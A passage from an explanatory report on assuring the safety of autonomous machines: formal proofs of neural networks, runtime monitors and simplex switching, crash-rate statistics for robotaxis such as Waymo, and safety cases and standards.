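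An easier precaution would have been to turn the 1997 finding into a coding rule and search each new version for a check followed by a sleep, a pattern people could recognise by eye. After the failure, the NASA group challenged itself to find the error over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they remembered the earlier bug. Others, who didn't know which lines were under suspicion, built a small model, and the checker found the deadlock. The exercise makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the group already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes.

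The group also had to simplify the event counter. It could grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so they had it count 0, 1, 2 and then start again. They hadn't proved that this simplification would preserve every error. Engineers can still confirm in the real code any bug the checker finds, but if it finds none, the code may still contain errors that the simplified model left out.

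### Proving something about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function, so it can be possible to prove properties of it even though no lines of code state its rules. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for large drones that looks up its advice in a table of expected costs. The table for horizontal turns takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. According to *Reluplex* (2017), researchers replaced it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

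Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Between the inputs and the scores, 300 units called ReLUs each calculate max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so an untested input between two tested ones could still produce a dangerous instruction.

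A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how a proof can cover all of them. Suppose that

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 2)

and the requirement is that y never exceeds 2. If x is below 0, both units give zero and y = 0. If x is between 0 and 2, only the first unit is active and y = x, which is at most 2. If x is above 2, both are active and y = x − (x − 2) = 2. These cases cover every possible x, which no number of tests could do.

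Each of the 300 units can be active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex, the program that the paper introduces, avoids trying most of them. It starts with the network's linear equations and looks for an input that would violate the requirement. At first it lets some units have inconsistent values, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit, considering the active and inactive cases separately, only if the unit has needed repair five times. After splitting about a tenth of the units, it could often resolve the rest without splitting them.

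| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never ranks as the worst choice | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested, in both versions |
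| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

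The researchers decided that the 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. They may be right, but in that case the requirement was wrong, and a person had to decide that. The proofs are also slightly less than certain, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time. Its safeguards made serious errors unlikely but didn't rule them out.

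The proofs for the first row took more than four and a half days of computing. In 2018, Shiqi Wang and colleagues at Columbia University published ReluVal, a tool that ran about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. It took under four hours to settle a property on which Reluplex had timed out after five days. ReluVal calculates the range of outputs for a whole range of inputs at once, and divides the inputs into smaller ranges if the output range is too wide to settle the property. Developers now compare such tools in a competition called VNN-COMP.

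None of this proves that two aircraft will stay apart, because the properties concern single pieces of advice. A collision depends on a long series of them, on how the aircraft responds and on what the other pilot does. Researchers also study a network together with the vehicle it controls, but this requires a model of the vehicle.

Camera perception is even harder to verify, mainly because nobody can write a formula that separates all images with a pedestrian from all images without one. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" is a simple condition on the inputs. Size is a lesser problem. A colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, compared with ACAS Xu's five inputs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and faster tools may keep raising the size limit.

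Researchers usually prove a weaker property, that the answer for a particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This helps against some attacks, but it covers only images that are nearly identical to the original, pixel by pixel. If the camera moves slightly, pixels along sharp edges change a lot, although a person would see the same scene. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still list how to specify perception as an open problem, even though one of their cases includes verified properties of a network that interprets sonar images.

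### Simulated scenarios

Developers therefore have to test perception on images and the whole machine in simulated scenarios. For the car at the pedestrian crossing, the scenarios might vary the woman's walking speed, her distance from the kerb, the car's speed, the road's grip, the height of the sun and the position of a parked van. Ten values for each give a million combinations, and four more variables would raise that to 10 billion. So developers sample the combinations, or use a search program that repeatedly changes the scenario to bring the car closer to a collision.

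A search is good at finding failures but doesn't show how common they are. Suppose that a dangerous combination arises in one real crossing in a million, and the developers include it in one simulated crossing in a hundred. In a million runs it appears 10,000 times, and the car hits the pedestrian in 50 of them. The estimated rate on real roads is then 0.5% of one in a million, or five collisions per billion crossings. If the combination is actually ten times more common, perhaps because a school has opened nearby, the true rate is ten times higher. Running more simulations won't correct the estimate, because the one-in-a-million figure came from outside the simulator.

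A simulator can also get the physics wrong, as it did for Schiaparelli's parachute, or leave out the terrain, as it did for ispace's lander. More realistic test equipment helps but takes longer to use. The Remote Agent's team had some very realistic testbeds, but they ran no faster than real time, a single run could take hours or days, and other teams needed them too. Simpler simulators exposed most of the 100 to 200 bugs that the team fixed over 18 months. Crude simulators are therefore useful, as long as nobody treats passing a simulated test as proof.

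### Grasping a dead rocket motor

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) combined proof, simulation, hardware tests and runtime monitors, and reported where their results differed. It examined software that directs a robot arm to reach the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, grip it and pull it closer. The software already existed, so the researchers had to work backwards from it.

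The researchers first modelled the system's parts, which led them to split one large piece of software into two. They then wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into logic. For example, the gripper had to apply a force of 180 newtons, and the arm had to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres.

Formalising the requirements lost some of their meaning. One requirement in plain English is that the software shall generate "several candidate grasping points". The formal version requires only that the number of candidates be at least zero, which is always true. Tools can prove this instantly, but the proof doesn't show that the software generates any candidates.

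The researchers next used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove properties of the software that processes the camera's depth data and chooses a grip. Dafny can't read the original Python code, so they translated it by hand and wrote simplified versions of its library functions. They proved, among other things, that the processed data are never empty. To make this true, they had one function return its original input whenever its filter would have removed every point, so the next step may receive points that the filter should have removed.

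The researchers generated runtime monitors for eight of the requirements. These are small programs that read the robot's messages and check each one. Monitoring is much simpler than model checking because it covers only one run. However, a monitor can give a final verdict on a rule such as "the data are never empty" only when the rule is broken or the run ends. The researchers ran the monitors on recorded logs after each trial, so the monitors could not have stopped the arm.

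They tested the monitors with one deliberate fault, reducing the grip force to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported a violation. This shows that the two monitors can detect a large fault, but not how often they would catch smaller ones. In the log, the gripper lost the target right after the low force reading, so even a live monitor might have had little time to help.

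The monitors proved more useful when nobody had planned a fault. The robot met the requirements for force and pulling distance in simulation but failed both on the laboratory hardware. The gripper's maximum force was 180 newtons, which it couldn't always reach, and the arm's safety mode cut the pull short. The researchers changed the requirements to 100–180 newtons and 0.2–0.5 metres, based on experiments. (The paper gives the distances in metres in one place and centimetres in another, but only metres fit the experiment.)

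It is reasonable to change a requirement that asks for more than the task needs, but it would be dangerous to do so merely because the machine failed. The important evidence is therefore that the weaker grip still holds, and in these experiments it held a motionless target. The target met the requirement to be motionless only because the researchers never set it in motion, whereas real debris often tumbles. They acknowledge that a robot in orbit would need a way to check that its target is motionless.

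### When a simple controller takes over

A monitor that works live can prevent a violation as well as record one. In a design called runtime assurance, or Simplex, a complex controller normally flies or drives the machine, and a monitor switches control to a much simpler one while the simpler one can still keep the machine safe. Engineers only need to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them, so the complex controller may contain neural networks that nobody can verify.

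*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot for inspecting rooms that contain radioactive material. The robot has a safety system, separate from its ordinary control software, that checks certain properties and takes corrective action if one fails. Developers verify the safety system using formal methods.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Take a multirotor drone that flies towards the edge of its permitted area. Its simple controller can only brake and hover. If the monitor waits until the drone reaches the boundary, the drone will cross it. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still stop in time. The condition resembles the formula for a safe following distance, but with a fixed boundary instead of a car in front:

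d ≤ e + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

- d is the estimated distance to the boundary.
- e is the largest error in that estimate.
- v is the drone's speed towards the boundary.
- T is the time between two checks plus the time the simple controller needs to take effect.
- a is the hardest the complex controller could accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the simple controller can always achieve.

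With e = 3 metres, v = 15 metres per second, T = 0.3 seconds, and a = 3 and b = 5 metres per second squared, the terms are 3 + 4.5 + 0.1 + 25.3, so the monitor must switch at about 33 metres. With a fixed margin of 10 metres, the drone could end up about 20 metres outside the area.

The formula makes the guarantee provable. If the drone passes a check, the simple controller has enough room to stop it even if the complex controller accelerates before the next check and that check fails. A drone that takes off well inside the area therefore always stays inside, whatever the complex controller does. The proof depends on the values assumed for e, a and b. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 39 metres. If somebody spoofs its satellite position by 50 metres, it may cross the boundary while the monitor still calculates a comfortable margin. The DART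 spacecraft's collision-avoidance function failed in this way because it used the same wrong estimates as the navigation software.

The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control to the complex controller. After braking normally, the drone would hover about 7 metres inside the boundary. The same formula requires only 3.2 metres for a stationary drone, so a monitor that used it for switching back would return control at once, and the complex controller might fly the drone towards the boundary again. A designer could require the drone to move well away from the boundary first, or have a remote supervisor approve the switch.

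Safety margins also limit what the machine can do. A drone that has to inspect a fence 5 metres inside the boundary can approach at only about 2.5 metres a second without triggering the monitor. And the design works only if some simple action is always safe. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so its simple controller has to turn, which takes at least 41 metres at 20 metres a second with a 45-degree bank. For a car in fast traffic, stopping in the lane may be as dangerous as carrying on.

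Researchers have applied the same idea to software that learns by trial and error. A "shield" blocks any action that could break a safety rule, during training and in use. Farrell and colleagues say the difficulty is producing a model of the surroundings that is both correct and useful, which is also the main difficulty with the drone's formula.

### Whether to prove more or test more

The case for proof is strongest where failures are rare and depend on exact timing or unusual combinations of inputs. The Remote Agent's deadlock went undetected in 300 hours of tests, and 1.5 million simulated encounters couldn't rule out a bad advisory from ACAS Xu. Fisher and colleagues note that the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures in aviation is typically below one per billion flight hours. Test flights alone couldn't demonstrate a rate that low.

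Supporters of large-scale testing can reply that most failures come from things nobody put in the model. Ordinary tests of the Remote Agent found at least 20 times as many bugs as SPIN did, although SPIN examined only a small part of the program. Running the grasping robot on real hardware exposed limits that neither the proofs nor the simulation had included. Camera perception usually has no specification to prove, so developers have to test it.

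The accidents described earlier give both sides some support. ispace's software probably did what its designers intended when it rejected the altimeter, so proving that it met its specification would not have saved the lander. But the list of assumptions behind a proof is often more useful than the proof itself. To attempt a proof, ispace's designers would have had to write down their assumption that the altitude never jumps by 3 kilometres, and somebody could then have checked it against the map of the new landing site.

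Machines can also check some assumptions during operation. Fisher and colleagues propose giving a robot a description of its parts and of the limits within which regulators approved it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the robot can stop relying on it or call its operator. Leahy and colleagues imagine machines that update their own verification by running new simulations, though they admit that somebody would then have to verify the software that does this.

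Recent plans for the field mostly propose a mixture of methods. In September 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for aviation, shipping and nuclear power, met researchers in Manchester. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the participants wanted simulation, physical tests and real-world trials, along with explicit assumptions and evidence that the safety system is independent of the AI.

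Engineers have tried combining these methods on a small scale. One team in the 2026 workshop report used model checking, simulation and physical experiments to study a robot that hands table legs to a person. They used the results of each method to correct the models and requirements of the others. Such correction is a better reason to combine methods than collecting favourable results, because three methods that share a wrong assumption can all give the same wrong result.

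How to combine evidence of different strengths into one argument is still an open question, according to Farrell and colleagues. Suppose a car's planner provably never drives into a pedestrian the cameras have detected, and the cameras detect 99.9% of pedestrians in tests. The proof doesn't cover the one in a thousand that the cameras miss, and the 99.9% applies only to streets like those in the tests.

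## What crash records can and cannot show

Unlike proofs and simulations, crash records include crashes whose causes nobody foresaw. A low enough crash rate over enough miles is therefore good evidence that a car is safe, even if nobody can verify its camera software. The number of miles needed depends on how rare the crashes are.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose that deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Once this has fallen to 5%, a fleet with no deaths can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below r, because a fleet with a rate of r would probably have had at least one by then. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

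n = −ln(0.05)/r

or about 3/r. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, used the human death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads. This was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n = 2.996/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites an official rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which reduces the required test distance to 252 million miles. The early estimate for 2025 is 36,640 deaths. If Americans drove as far as in 2024, the rate was about 1.11 and the required distance rises to 270 million miles, because it takes more driving to show that a machine is safer when the death rate is lower.

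Each death during the count increases the distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. A Poisson calculation, which suits small counts, gives these distances for the 2024 rate:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.19 per 100 million |
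|---|---|
| 0 | 252 million |
| 1 | 399 million |
| 2 | 529 million |
| 6 | 995 million |
| 10 | 1,425 million |

A fleet with half the human death rate would have about six deaths in a billion miles, so it would have to drive roughly that far to show that it was safer. Philip Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take 2 billion miles.

We can answer the question much sooner with injury records because injuries are far more common than deaths. RAND put the 2013 rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo's fleet drove that far in a week in February 2026.

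### Two deaths and the wrong denominator

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles of driving, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this made Waymo's death rate higher than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

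The calculation doesn't compare like with like. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that death by the miles driven by both cars, but Waymo's rate divides it by the miles of the Waymo car alone. A fairer benchmark is how often each human driver is involved in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides this figure for the areas where Waymo operated. The study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counts 4,895 such involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate Waymo would have had 2.8 by then. It had two, which is slightly fewer, but the 95% interval around its rate runs from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so the record was consistent with a car much safer than a human driver and with one more than twice as dangerous.

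Raifman, Koopman and Waymo itself agree that the company's cars haven't driven enough to show whether they reduce deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths. It points instead to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver on surface streets in five areas, up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts.

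| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for differences this large. Any serious error would have to be in the "expected" column or in how Waymo's crashes are counted.

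Waymo calculates the human rates from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this increase, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 700 and the reduction would be 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

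The choice of area matters more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but the human rate in the IIHS study is only 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo's cars drive mainly in its densest parts, where crashes are more common. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would shrink to 47% if measured against the lower figure. That comparison would be too harsh, since Waymo's count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported, but it shows that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the company's own choice of area.

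The serious-injury figure could miss some crashes, because Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the severity "unknown" if the report isn't available in time. Even if five such crashes were missing, the total would be 8 against 58, a reduction of 86%.

Waymo's employees wrote the comparison. Their method passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles, but the newer results have not been peer reviewed. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the figures who agreed that they would be more credible from somebody else, but said that no one else had taken on the work.

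### Outside checks

IIHS has since done so. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA under a rule called the Standing General Order, and Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They dropped those that weren't real crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

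Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction in crashes varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, with no clear difference in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

This is the best independent evidence so far, but it is a preprint, its data end before Waymo opened its freeway service, and the mileage still comes from Waymo. The judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective, but police involvement supports them. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers called reportable and 16% of the others.

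The companies also write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify such descriptions and compared the results with the coded points of contact. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but the wording evidently affects how a crash is classified.

In a preprint, Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars from all companies than for human drivers. The driverless share was 19% to 56% of the human share, depending on how he defined a reportable crash. For rear-end crashes, he used the coded contact points instead of the descriptions, and found that driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Among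 human drivers, the two numbers are equal by definition. The comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but the rear-end result is consistent with the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rarely run into the car ahead.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't rely on police reports. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's cars are newer than most, so the study also compared them with recent human-driven models. The reductions were then 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference.

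### Empty cars and slow streets

A robotaxi can have fewer occupant injuries than a taxi simply because it carries fewer people. Koopman points out that each carries one passenger half the time, but the taxi also always has a driver. The taxi therefore averages 1.5 occupants and the robotaxi 0.5, so he would expect a third of the harm to occupants in the robotaxi even if both crashed equally often.

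Jang finds that somebody was hurt in 28% of reportable driverless crashes and 66% of those with human drivers, but that the driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of the 82% reduction Waymo reports, because Koopman's factor of three would produce a reduction of only 67% even if every injury happened inside the robotaxi. Waymo adds that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries. IIHS's 68% also includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

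Differences in roads are harder to correct for. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, told Zipper that Waymo's miles are mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, so the comparison is "not apples to apples". Leaving freeways out of the human figures only partly corrects for this. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust for this difference because nobody had mileage by speed limit, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from slower streets. None of the cities has much snow, so the record doesn't show how safely Waymo's cars drive in it.

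Critics also dispute using the average human driver as the standard. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA objects in the headline of *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) that this makes the average too easy to beat. Teoh and colleagues agree that a below-average crash rate doesn't make a car "safe". The average is still the right benchmark for whether a robotaxi reduces crashes compared with today's traffic, but an attentive driver is a better benchmark for whether a particular crash was avoidable.

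### Software and staff that change during the count

Waymo's total combines years of driving by different versions of its software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because miles driven with earlier software are weak evidence about the new version. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty update might have caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Waymo wouldn't address this directly, but said it tests and reviews every major update before release.

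Koopman's proposal is practical for injuries. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's usual rate would produce about 3 injury crashes a week. If an update made the cars as bad as the company's human benchmark, there would be about 15, and the company would notice within a week. For deaths, a reset would mean waiting more than a year after each update, even if no one died. A weekly total also might not reveal a fault that only affects how the cars behave around school buses, since such a fault might not cause any crashes.

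Cummings also argues that a company can't claim its car is safe without describing the "human babysitting" the car receives. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that its remote assistance met industry standards. Even so, the crash rate reflects the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff. It is a fair measure of the present service but may not hold if each person has to help twice as many cars.

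### Who bears the risk

A lower total of injury crashes can hide a change in who gets hurt. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's car was usually the one in front, so people in the car behind benefit less than others, though their risk has not risen.

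The sources differ on cyclists. Waymo reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where it would expect 65 from human drivers. IIHS counted 3 reportable crashes with cyclists, which is 19% above the rate for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below to 269% above. Three crashes are too few to confirm or contradict Waymo's result.

The comparison leaves out some crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to pass a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The account mentions no contact with the Waymo. Waymo excludes such crashes because police databases don't list vehicles that made no contact, and it also excludes freeways. These exclusions keep the comparison consistent, but a car that drives oddly could cause crashes around it without affecting its own record.

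More driving would also create more risk. Waymo says its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but what matters is how much human driving it replaces. Robotaxis that drive half their miles empty have to drive 200 miles to carry passengers 100. At 18% of the human rate, those 200 miles involve as many injury crashes as 36 miles of human driving. The service reduces crashes only if more than 36 of the 100 passenger miles replace human driving, rather than train journeys, walks or trips that nobody would have made. That seems likely in most American cities, but crash records can't confirm it.

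### Danger without a crash

Scripps News describes a June 2026 CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or passing within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called these largely isolated and said that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. Both may be true, since Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Without a count of how often human drivers do the same, the incidents don't show whether robotaxis make such manoeuvres more or less often than people do.

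Incidents without injuries still matter, because a crash often requires two mistakes. If a car drives into a closed work zone and the workers get out of its way, the injury rate stays the same. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after such incidents, while the company was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Raw totals can also mislead by making a growing fleet look less safe. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

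### Tesla and Zoox

Waymo's competitors report crashes to NHTSA but don't have to report mileage, and neither Tesla nor Zoox publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. IIHS counted 10 possibly reportable crashes for Zoox from 2021 to 2024, all with a human supervisor. Whether that record is good or bad depends on the distance driven. It is also weak evidence about the safety of Zoox's present service, whose vehicles have no steering wheel.

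Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started to give some rides without one in early 2026. An employee who can stop the car may prevent crashes, so crashes on the two kinds of ride should be counted separately. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its 2025 robotaxi crashes from the public as confidential, so the method IIHS used can't be applied to them.

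A small fleet's crash record reveals little about its safety, even when its mileage is known. After a million miles without an injury crash, a company could claim only that its rate was probably below 3 injury crashes per million miles, slightly under Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. Other companies can't rely on Waymo's record, because their sensors and software are different. IIHS judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, against 18% of Waymo's, although the two companies' cars drove some of the same San Francisco streets.

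IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Researchers will also have to allow for NHTSA raising the damage threshold for crash reports in June 2025, because a company's total of reported crashes could have fallen that summer without any improvement in its cars.

### Ships, drones and spacecraft

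The arithmetic applies to any machine, but only road fleets are large enough to use it. Suppose crewed cargo ships average one serious accident per 50 years of service. To show that autonomous ships do better, their owners would need 150 ship-years without a serious accident. Five ships would take 30 years to reach that total, and most of their software would change in that time.

Counting encounters instead of years helps a little. Even if all 107 of the container ship *Suzaku*'s avoidance manoeuvres had been faultless, they would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 36, and a ship in busy water might face dozens of encounters a day.

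Drones make far more trips, but the evidence is spread across many operators and designs. If ten designs each make 10,000 flights without a crash, each design's crash rate can be put below about 1 in 3,300 flights. Pooling the flights would lower that limit to about 1 in 33,000, but it would hide one bad design among nine good ones. The records are also incomplete. Under the standard American rules for small commercial drones, an operator must report an accident only if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, so a crash in an empty field can go unrecorded.

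The formula also assumes that crashes happen independently, but the crashes of Amazon's two MK30 drones in Oregon were not independent. A drone fleet can complete a million flights safely and then lose many aircraft in an afternoon. Cars that all receive an update overnight can also crash in large numbers after a long safe record.

Most deep-space missions are one-offs. After n successes and no failures, the highest failure probability that fits the record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% for one success. NASA has landed two Mars rovers, Curiosity and Perseverance, by lowering them on cables from a hovering rocket stage. Two successes rule out only failure probabilities above 78%, and the second lander had a navigation system that the first lacked. Operators of large satellite constellations can compile useful statistics because they fly thousands of similar spacecraft. For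 a lander, one detailed reconstruction of a crash is more useful than the success rate.

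## Safety cases and permission to operate

Waymo needed years of driving to build up its injury record, and someone had to allow its cars on the road before that record existed. Builders of new ships, drones and landers also need permission before they have a record, and most have no prospect of ever building up a large enough one. Whoever gives permission therefore has to judge an argument about what the machine will do.

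### A safety case for a small survey vessel

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe under stated conditions. It presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also states the doubts that remain. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose a company wants to map the seabed in a wind farm with an uncrewed vessel 5 metres long. Software steers the vessel and avoids traffic, while a remote supervisor watches and can take control. The company claims that in this wind farm, by day and in waves of up to 1 metre, the vessel will collide in fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters with other craft. It argues that a collision happens only if both craft fail to keep clear. If each fails in 1 encounter in 100, both fail in 1 in 10,000, which is comfortably inside the limit. (The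 figures are invented.)

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The survey vessel keeps clear in 99 of 100 encounters | 200 staged encounters with 2 failures | The trials took place in nearly calm water |
| Crews of other craft keep clear in 99 of 100 | Observation of 1,000 passes | The skippers knew about the trial |
| If the engine or radio link fails, the vessel anchors and alerts the supervisor | 50 deliberate failures at sea | It can't anchor over the wind farm's power cables |
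| The vessel leaves before the waves exceed 1 metre | Forecasts and a wave sensor | The trip to shelter takes 40 minutes |

The argument could fail even if both failure rates are right. Suppose all the failures happen when the waves are close to 1 metre high, which is the case in 1 encounter in 20. In 1 out of 5 of those encounters, waves block the view from the vessel's low cameras, and they hide its low hull from the other skipper equally often. Each craft still fails in 1 encounter in 100 overall, but both fail in 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/5 of encounters, or 1 in 500, which is 20 times the rate the company calculated.

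The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Two failures in 200 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%, which would raise the collision rate to roughly 1 in 3,200 even if the failures were independent. A software update could make the trials out of date. The table may also be missing a claim, since nothing in it covers divers.

The company could run more trials in rough water, or limit the survey to waves of up to half a metre until it has run them. The column of doubts makes that choice possible, because without it a reviewer would see four claims, each with evidence, and might reasonably approve the vessel.

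### What the standards require

Safety standards list doubts that engineers have to address. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electronics, such as a broken camera cable. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest design and testing requirements. A driverless car has no driver to respond to a fault, so its developers can rarely use driver control to justify a less strict level.

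ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when low sun blinds a working camera. Developers classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. They redesign the car to deal with the known hazards and search for the unknown ones. The standard is meant to prevent accidents like Uber's crash in Tempe, where the car's sensors detected the pedestrian but its software misinterpreted her. Deciding when to stop searching is difficult because nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown.

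York's machine learning guidance, AMLAS, applies to software that engineers train on labelled examples before use. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes its six stages, which engineers work through during development, returning to earlier stages when later findings require it. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would have to turn "avoid people" into a required detection rate at a given distance, then argue that the training pictures include enough night scenes, wheelchairs and umbrellas. A second York guide, SACE, covers the whole machine, including what it does when it leaves its operating conditions.

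UL 4600, published in 2020 with Philip Koopman as its principal author, requires a safety case for the complete vehicle. It lists many topics that the case must either address or justify leaving out. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements during operation that would reveal a false assumption. For the survey vessel, this could mean counting how often another craft passes within 50 metres. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could both comply while accepting quite different risks.

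Chance and colleagues point out that conventional standards assume engineers can write complete requirements before a machine goes into use. They want certification to continue during operation, especially for machines that keep learning. UL 4600's in-service measurements partly achieve this, but only if somebody has the authority to stop the machine when the results are poor.

### Cars: certify first or approve first

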